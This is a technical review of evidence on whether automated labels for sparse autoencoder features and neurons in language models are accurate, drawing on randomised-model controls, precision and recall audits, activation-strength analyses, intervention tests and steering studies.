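In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained subject model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and its decoder contains the directions used to rebuild the activations. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions.

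- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

Korznikov and colleagues labelled 200 features from each SAE and tested each label by detection on 50 activating and 50 random texts. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. It also came close on three other common measures of SAE quality, including one that tests whether editing features changes a model's factual answers as intended. They conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, but present this as a criticism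 of the measures and not of SAEs in general.

The result is less surprising than "random" suggests. Detection depends only on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn that from the data. Even its decoder had considerable freedom. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can therefore give d a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that fits the data. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

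The frozen encoder is a stricter test, because random directions largely determine when its features fire. Korznikov and colleagues report that roughly 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. They also looked at the best-scoring features of the restricted SAEs and found labels for broad concepts, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A trained subject model produces similar activations for texts with similar meanings, so a random direction may point towards a group of related texts, and with 73,728 features in the SAE, some probably do.

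### Why some random features score high and others low

Paulo and colleagues built a random SAE, which scored only a little above chance. Heap and colleagues instead randomised the networks and trained SAEs on them, and these SAEs scored as well as those trained on real networks.

| Control | Subject model | Encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | trained | random | 0.54 detection, 0.55 fuzzing |
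| Randomised models (Heap and colleagues) | random | trained | close to trained models |
| Noise control (Heap and colleagues) | trained, with noise as input | trained | near chance |
| Soft-frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | trained | trained | 0.87 detection, against 0.90 |
| Frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | trained | random, with learned thresholds | about 30% of features above 0.7 |

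Scores are high when researchers train the encoder on activations that depend consistently on the text. Training tends to produce features that fire on particular tokens or topics, and it can do this even if the subject model has learned nothing. Most random directions respond to a mixture of tokens, which a short label can't describe. When the input is noise, the activations have no consistent relation to the text, so training doesn't help.

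*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a way to find features directly in a model's raw dimensions, without training an SAE. The method's scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 on three models with random weights, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one feature, which responded to an incoherent mixture including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

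Paulo and colleagues' random SAE and the frozen encoder both use random directions on trained Gemma models, but their results differ. Only a quarter of the random SAE's labels scored above 0.59 for detection. The frozen encoder's learned thresholds may have removed weak activations that fit no pattern. The two experiments also used different models, explainers and ways of choosing examples, and neither tested the effect of each difference separately.

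### What the controls show about the labels

Detection and fuzzing don't test whether the subject model learned the feature. The label "vegetables" can be accurate even in a network with random weights. The randomised models are therefore strong evidence that a high score doesn't prove learned structure, but much weaker evidence that the labels are inaccurate. Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but later changed the title to one about the metrics.

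The noise control is encouraging because its labels failed on new texts. With fresh noise for every token, the texts that activate a feature differ from other texts almost entirely by chance, so no label could reliably tell them apart. A score well above 0.5 would have meant that something in the test revealed the answer, such as the position of the marks, as Chen suspected of Neuronpedia's tests. The result doesn't show that the test can detect a label that is roughly right but too broad.

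The noise control also gives a small sample of what an explainer writes when its examples have no pattern. All 16 printed labels name something, usually a list of word types such as prepositions, articles and nouns. Only one includes a statement that there is "no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out as a prominent pattern". Descriptions this vague should fit almost any set of examples, according to the earlier arithmetic. The labels scored between 0.39 and 0.57.

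However, a high score on a randomised model doesn't always mean that the label is right. The paper prints 32 labels for the two randomised versions in the table of averages. Of these, 18 scored above 0.9, and at least four of those 18 don't match the examples beside them. One label, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scores 0.95, but its examples contain the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and "découvrir". Another, for organisations and places where people gather, scores 0.94, but most of its examples contain the name Ethel. The explainer may have based these labels on examples that the paper doesn't print, but the labels would still leave out the pattern in the printed ones.

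The same kind of error occurs in the trained model. One label describes words beginning with "Re", often indicating repetition or return. It scores 0.96, although the printed examples are names such as Kreber and Krieger. Randomising the network did not cause this kind of error, and comparing average scores for trained and random models would not reveal it.

### Measures beyond the average score

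Token spread, or how many different tokens a feature fires on, is the simplest measure that separates trained models from randomised ones. In the randomised models, labels tend to score worse as their features fire on more kinds of token. Only the trained models have features that fire on many different tokens and still have high-scoring labels. Counting these features would be more informative than averaging all the scores, but it would miss any single-token features that the model learned and uses.

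Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, test whether features reappear when they retrain an SAE. They note that explainers can write plausible labels even for random networks, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature will reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

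Features that reappeared in nearly every run had better labels on average than those that almost never reappeared, and 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features as a group occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. This suggests that each SAE divides a real structure differently, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. A stable feature can also have a wrong label, because stability measures only whether the feature reappears.

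*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features from image models with attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. One score measures how closely the firing of a small group of features matches an attribute. Another uses pairs of images that differ in only one attribute and tests whether the matching features switch on or off as expected. Both scores dropped clearly for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the score based on image pairs fell almost to zero. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of the three existing measures tested.

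These scores need human annotations and don't measure the quality of written labels. Klotz and colleagues also randomised the SAE or its activations, but not the weights of the image model. Detection and fuzzing already separate trained SAEs from untrained ones in language models, so training an SAE on an image model with random weights would be a harder test.

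## High-scoring labels that misdescribe when a feature fires

Some of the labels that scored above 0.9 on randomised networks did not match the examples printed beside them. To find out how common such errors are, researchers have to test high-scoring labels on texts that the scoring did not use. Several groups have done this for neurons and SAE features. Most of the labels they tested were at least partly right, but many missed much of what makes a feature fire, or covered texts that do not activate it.

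### An audit of 300 top-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI labels for GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron's value on that word or phrase was above zero. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

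The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. A typical neuron failed to fire on about a third of the words that fit its label, and the label missed half of the words on which the neuron did fire. The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero.

The precision figure is more damaging than the recall figure. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a stricter threshold could not have raised precision and would probably have lowered it. The same rule makes recall a stricter measure, because a neuron's weakest responses count as much as its strongest. The test also gives rare and common words equal weight, so if a neuron for colours responds to "red" but not to "magenta", its label will be more precise on ordinary text than on a list of 20 colours.

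Among these 300 labels, the original score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range, so labels scoring 0.9 may still be better than labels scoring 0.3. But raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably not have removed the bad labels.

The table gives three of the published cases.

| Label | Neuron fired, as expected | Neuron did not fire, though the word fits | Neuron fired, though nothing fits |
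|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery" | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | a sentence about opening a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | a sentence about twisting a doorknob |

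### What the neurons were responding to

Huang and colleagues found that the neuron for days of the week also fired on names of internet platforms, such as "Google" and "Facebook", when they followed the word "on". The days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron therefore seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days and platforms share, which the explainer mislabeled as a topic. That pattern can't be the whole rule, because the neuron also fired on "every Wednesday evening", which has no "on".

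Some labels named only one end of a scale. One neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers tested it with pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron responded about as strongly to words for large changes as to words for small ones. Another neuron, labelled for the word "below", also fired on "above". The researchers read 100 labels that had missed some activations and found at least six errors of this kind. Small changes to the wording would probably fix them.

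Most of the missed activations had no such link to the label. In these cases, the neurons fired on words that formed a coherent group of their own, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons. No rewording of "days of the week" would also cover Philadelphia. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

Vague wording, like the "years between 2000 and 2003" mentioned earlier, also makes labels hard to test. More than 30% of all OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where "related" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, but their test still depended on how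 GPT-3.5 interpreted each label.

SAE features are supposed to be less polysemantic than neurons, but their published labels can fail the same test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label was about third-person singular verbs. New texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which was responding to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label is too broad in the same way as "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example. Another Neuronpedia label described instructions for web development, and texts written from it also produced no activation. Both cases were selected to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such labels are.

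### How the fit changes with activation strength

Part of the low recall in the GPT-2 audit may come from weak activations, which OpenAI's explainer was never shown. Researchers at Anthropic have measured how well a description fits at different activation strengths. Their measure, "specificity", is the share of activations on which the described concept is present, which is the label's recall measured separately for weak and strong activations.

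Bricken and colleagues did this for a few features whose concept a simple program can recognise. One fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25% when the feature is barely active. Even the weakest activations carry some information, since Arabic is about 190 times as common among them as in the training text.

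A program can also make a good feature look bad. The same researchers tested a feature for DNA sequences with a program that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. In all but two of the examples where the program and the feature gave different results, the error was in the program, which missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, for instance.

To check more features, one of the researchers rated how well a single interpretation fit each part of a feature's or neuron's activation range, without knowing which were SAE features and which were neurons. The ratings covered 412 parts of these ranges across 162 features and neurons. Stronger activations were again more consistent with the interpretation than weaker ones. The researchers had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when you read only their top examples.

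Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same decline in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose four features with straightforward descriptions and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well they matched its description. The strongest activations all matched closely. One feature fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Another, for transit infrastructure, fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through.

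Templeton and colleagues suggest several causes. The model might use a feature's strength to represent how confident it is that a concept is present, or how central an example is. Training might have separated the features imperfectly, or other features that point in similar directions might interfere. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly in weaker activations. Only the last of these would be an error by the explainer, and we can't tell from specificity alone which cause is responsible.

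Anthropic's researchers aren't very worried about weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's output more. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to the post, Anthropic's own ratings show that when this feature activates at a typical strength, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. The author estimates from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough for the name to fit.

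Both sides could be right, because they count differently. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 100 times on text about the bridge with an average strength of 10, and 900 times on other text with an average strength of 1. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but these account for 1,000 of the 1,900 units of total strength, or 53%. A commenter on the post proposed weighting activations by strength in roughly this way, but added that weak activations still affect the model.

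A label that fits only strong activations is good enough for some uses, such as setting the feature to a very high value to change what the model writes. The post contrasts this with a monitor that shuts down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires too often. If most activations have nothing to do with code errors, the monitor will raise many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce these but let some real errors through.

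### Labels that cover the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng proposed a different kind of label for neurons in image classifiers, where they had found that the strongest activations account for little of a neuron's effect. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c₁ | x) is the probability that the image contains the first concept and w₁ is that concept's weight. In an invented example, the label "3 × skiing + 1 × dog" predicts a strong activation for a ski slope and a weak one for a dog. An ordinary label would have to leave out the dogs or give them equal importance. For the neuron described earlier that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, the published formula begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Three older methods described only its response to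 snow.

The researchers found the weights by fitting a linear model to the neuron's activations on all the training images, including images that activated it only weakly. They then used the model to predict activations on 10,000 new images. For a standard classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best older method. Some of that gain may come from having more concepts in the label rather than from covering the whole range of activations, since the older methods gave one description per neuron.

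Even the weighted labels left most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with those predicted from its label and measured how much the classifier's loss changed. Perfect predictions would score 1, and using the neuron's average value for every image would score 0. The weighted labels averaged 0.07, and the best older labels averaged 0.02.

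### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature

Specificity measures whether a concept is present when the feature fires. A label can pass that test at every activation strength and still have low precision, because the feature may not respond to most texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues said they found it harder to measure whether a feature fires when its concept is present. As a basic check, they showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

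Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson reported a larger test on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 text snippets to each of the four concepts on a scale from 0 to 10. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, so they studied only the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They used a generous rule, counting a feature as active if it fired anywhere in a 128-token snippet.

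The features mostly failed to fire, even on snippets that Claude and the researchers considered highly relevant. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from regrowing (relevance rating 10), and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat (rating 9). Anthropic had picked these features as clear examples, and the descriptions fit their strong activations well. But someone who used the features to find texts about brain science or tourism would miss most of those texts.

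Other features often fired where these did not. One fired close to the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences feature was often inactive. Another, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. Turner and colleagues concluded that several features may each cover part of a broad concept, although they could not explain all the missed snippets this way. If so, a label such as "brain sciences" is too broad for any single feature.

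### When the feature may be at fault

Testing a feature on texts chosen by its label makes it hard to tell a bad label from an unreliable feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating examples with the active tokens marked, asked it for new texts with the same properties, and measured what share of ten new texts activated the feature. They call this share the feature's sensitivity.

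In early experiments, prompts that contained examples and a machine-written label produced texts that were less likely to activate the feature than prompts with examples alone. The researchers suspect some of the labels were too general.

For their main test, they sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 2,061 remained, and 1,347 of these had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of those 1,347, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so a few of the 82 may be due to chance, but chance can't explain many of the 23.

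The researchers then checked whether the new texts resembled the old ones. Annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4.1-mini, but did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real activating text for the same feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
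| Written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The annotators could hardly tell the failed texts from real activating ones. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper, but their judgments of texts for other features show that they didn't accept everything.

In these cases the label may be as good as the examples allow, and the error may come from how the feature behaves. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause, called absorption. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so the mathematics feature may stop firing on algebra, which the algebra feature already covers. The label "mathematics" would then fit every activating example but wrongly predict that the feature fires on algebra. As with the feature for words beginning with "sta", the activating examples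 don't show the exception.

A feature may also have a precise firing condition that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators identified, in which case the label would be incomplete but the feature perfectly reliable. The researchers list eight features with label scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts. Three of these may have failed simply because GPT-4.1-mini put the trigger at the very start, where the feature had no earlier text to respond to.

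Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but it found poor sensitivity in only 82 of 1,347 features, or about 6%. The figure for the whole SAE could be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed nearly 80% of the sample, and the remaining features are probably simpler than average. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

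Low label scores can mislead too. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but poorly scoring labels. Most of these features seemed to have a clear meaning, and the researchers attributed the low scores to noise in the scoring.

### A hand check of 50 recent labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 Delphi labels, which Claude Haiku 4.5 generated for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each label had to meet the same requirements as the experts' labels described earlier, such as clear boundaries, and also had to be short and cover most of the feature's activations. Nineteen of the 50 (38%) failed at least one requirement.

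| Main fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the feature is better described by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the factually wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Another label from Delphi attributed activations to the preposition "on" when they came from nouns related to television. It described a topic as a grammatical pattern, the reverse of the error in the label for days of the week.

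The 38% is the share of labels that failed a demanding standard, not the share that were false. Only nine of the 50 labels (18%) misdescribe when the feature fires, seven because their scope is wrong and two because they are factually wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. For factual errors alone, the range is about 1% to 13%. Both ranges assume that the researchers judged the labels correctly.

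### Why the experts' labels scored badly

If Delphi's labels have these faults, better labels should score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi's labels for 27 features with labels from an AI agent they had built and from interpretability experts.

| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

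The experts had the best overall score on only one of the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring is at fault. They say that a feature's strongest examples often seem to fit a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of activations, are much noisier. An expert who tries to cover both has to add conditions, which makes the label harder for the scorer to apply. This would explain why the expert's "so far" label, described earlier, scored low.

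The embedding scores give some support to this view. They don't require a language model to follow a label's conditions, and the experts were less than two points behind on this measure.

Alternatively, the experts' labels may really predict activations less well. The experts tested unusual inputs and changed the features' values, so they may have given too much space to behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. One of their labels, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% for detection and 26.5% for fuzzing. A scorer that was guessing should get about half the answers right, so scores this low mean that the label, as the scorer understood it, pointed towards the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, but they don't report how it did on the texts used for scoring.

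Both explanations probably apply to some features. The "so far" label favours the first, but the grammatical label is harder to defend. People could settle this by applying the experts' labels to the test texts themselves. If they predicted the activations well, the problem would be the scorer. Until then, 27 features and one small scoring model are too little evidence to conclude that careful labels are worse, or that the scoring method can't identify better ones.

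Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that some features have no good short label. They sorted the 27 features by how much of their activation came from a single token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% across the three tests for the five most concentrated features, and 76.7% for the five most spread out. All three kinds of label did worst on the most spread-out features, as we would expect if the SAE's features were part of the problem, though each group is tiny.

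### An agent that could test its own labels

The agent used the same small model as Delphi, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it could do more than read a fixed set of examples. It could request weak activations, write texts that should or shouldn't activate the feature, compare pairs that differed in one element, and look for inputs that would disprove its current idea. For one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that they did not activate the feature, which responded to recorded evidence, not to video in general. The agent also corrected Delphi's mistake about the preposition "on".

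These tests did not improve the average score. The agent's labels averaged 81.6% across the three measures, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's, and each method had the best label for 13 features. The agent often used its tools poorly. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then made 45 attempts to reword the label to gain 2% without investigating further. In several runs, it found a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It also lost track of early findings in investigations that ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, although a tool for saving notes helped.

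The agent's labels became more like Delphi's as the researchers revised its instructions, because labels in that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that advantage may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling all 16,384 features of a small SAE would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

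## Labels that describe the input when the feature acts on the output

In the hand check of 50 recent labels, seven described the texts that activate a feature when a description of its effect on the model's output would have been better. An explainer given only activating texts can describe what they have in common, but it can't determine the feature's effect on the output, because the texts don't show what the model would have written if the feature had been stronger or absent.

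### The "reputation" feature

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call it an output feature, meaning a feature whose effect on the model's output is easy to explain in words.

In all the activating texts, a word about reputation is likely to come next, but an explainer can detect this only by predicting how each text might continue. Suppose the feature fires on the last word of "the scandal damaged the firm's", "years of honest work earned her a good" and "the rumours ruined his". These words have little in common, so an explainer might label the feature "possessives and adjectives in texts about people and companies". Paulo and colleagues point out that describing such a feature from its inputs means approximating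 the subject model's own computation up to that point. This gets harder as models become more capable, while the feature's effect on the output may stay simple.

The label about possessives and adjectives fits the texts, so it would be incomplete rather than invented. It becomes false if someone reads it as a causal claim that strengthening the feature produces more possessives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* says that a test on unseen texts is not enough to support a causal claim, and that an intervention must change the feature and produce the predicted effect. Even then, according to the survey, the result supports a claim about the intervention, and explaining how the model behaves without it takes further evidence.

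### Why activations don't settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two features that have the same value on every text, so that x₁ = x₂, and a model whose output is x₂. Across texts, x₁ predicts the output perfectly, but changing x₁ alone has no effect on it. If the output were x₁ instead, the recorded values would be the same, but raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1.

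Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves a model's activations in a direction that a sample of natural text never covers, the activations and outputs on that text don't determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect. Researchers would also need to restrict what function the model might be computing.

The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" illustrates the problem. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this kind of question barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but they also tested single-feature removals in four models. Among removals that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the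 output is to small changes, got the direction right 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 17 to 35% for predictions from a regression on activations. The comparison puts the regression at a disadvantage because it used only the last token of each prompt and often predicted no change, which counted as a mistake.

### Swapping a neuron's value between runs

Huang and colleagues audited labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found low precision and recall. They also tested whether labels such as "years" hold as causal claims about the neurons.

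1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
3. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one and let the model finish from there.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

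If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task, though it might in another. Each failure is therefore only weak evidence against a label, while one success is strong evidence for it.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They also swapped groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which make up about 27% of labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels and scores did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by number labels did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant words and not on others.

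The third method also used only activations, so knowing what a neuron fires on did help to find the neurons that mattered. The labels recorded that information poorly. Some of their failure in this test therefore probably comes from misdescribing the input, rather than from describing the input when the output mattered.

Huang and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a single neuron may be too small a unit to carry a concept. Swapping all the neurons did change the answers. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively, but even these numbered about 1,280. If so many neurons carry the year, swapping one leaves the others set to 2023, and the model can still answer 2024. A neuron could then fail the test even though it contributes to the concept in its label. SAE features are meant to be better units, so the result may not apply to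 them.

### Scoring a label by its effect on the output

Paulo and colleagues designed a score for output features, called intervention scoring. The explainer reads ten prompts, each cut off at the first token that activates the feature, along with the next tokens that become more likely when the researchers amplify the feature. From these it writes a label such as "numbers". The subject model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer reads each passage and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the passage contains in an amplified amount. The score is the average of

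log p(label | text with the feature amplified) − log p(label | ordinary text)

The score is ln 10, or about 2.3, if amplifying the feature makes the label ten times as likely, and it should be close to zero if the label is unrelated to the effect. A very strong intervention would make almost any feature easy to label, because the model would write the same words after every prompt. The researchers therefore compare features using interventions of equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

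Features from a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than random features, and real labels had higher scores than shuffled ones. In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores are for different labels, since the fuzzing score is for a label written from activating texts and the intervention score is for one written from changes in the output. The correlation therefore suggests only that features that are hard to describe by their inputs tend to be slightly easier to describe by their effects, not that labels with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects. It nearly disappeared in the early layers, where interventions had no clear effect to describe, and in the last layer, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

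### Labels written from output effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels written from activating texts with labels from two sources that need less compute.

- **Vocabulary projection:** they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
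- **Token change:** they amplify the feature on 32 random prompts, and the explainer reads the tokens whose scores change most.

Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the subject model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified instead. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so a label would pass a third of the time by chance.

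For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from vocabulary projection and 55% for labels from token change. Labels that combined activating texts with output effects did best, at up to about 66%. Combining the two also raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%. Some of that gain may come from the combined labels being longer, which gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

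An example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues shows why it helps to combine input and output labels. A feature fires in texts about business and financial competition, and amplifying it produces words about war. Each label is true, but only the two together suggest "trade war" or "bidding war". They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features.

| How the input label and the output label relate | Share of features |
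|---|---|
| They describe the same thing | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of what the feature does | 23% |
| The output label names a broader concept | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

They considered labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

An explainer can also use output effects to describe a feature that has no activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data, basing them on the features' output tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one group of SAEs and 9% in another. But both methods describe features through words, so they work poorly for features that track something such as a token's position in the text.

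### Whether a well-labelled feature can steer the model

People often use labels to choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how this can fail. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary", and its vocabulary projection also consists of spellings of "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "the word 'primary'" would correctly describe the feature's input but not its effect. Vocabulary projection would lead to the same mistake, because it uses only the feature's direction and doesn't test what the rest of the model does with it.

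A feature in layer 22 showed the reverse. Its projection consists of forms of "hair" and includes none of the tokens that activate it most. Steering with the feature at moderate strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

To find such features, Arad and colleagues amplify each feature after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely its projected tokens become. Features that did well on this test rarely fired on those tokens. Most features in the first half of the model matched their input, and most in the last third matched their output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports a similar shift in Llama 3.1 8B, found from the weights alone. Labels written from activating texts are therefore probably least informative about effects in the later layers, where Paulo and colleagues found the reputation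 feature.

Arad and colleagues report that steering improved two- to threefold after they dropped features with weak output effects, but their baseline was another group's published scores. In their own rerun on Gemma 2 9B, the steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07. The filter doesn't make any feature steer better, and a concept whose only feature has been dropped can no longer be steered this way.

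SAEs with better-scoring labels tend to be somewhat better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.30 between label scores and steering scores. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with better-scoring labels is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with the fewest active features per token.

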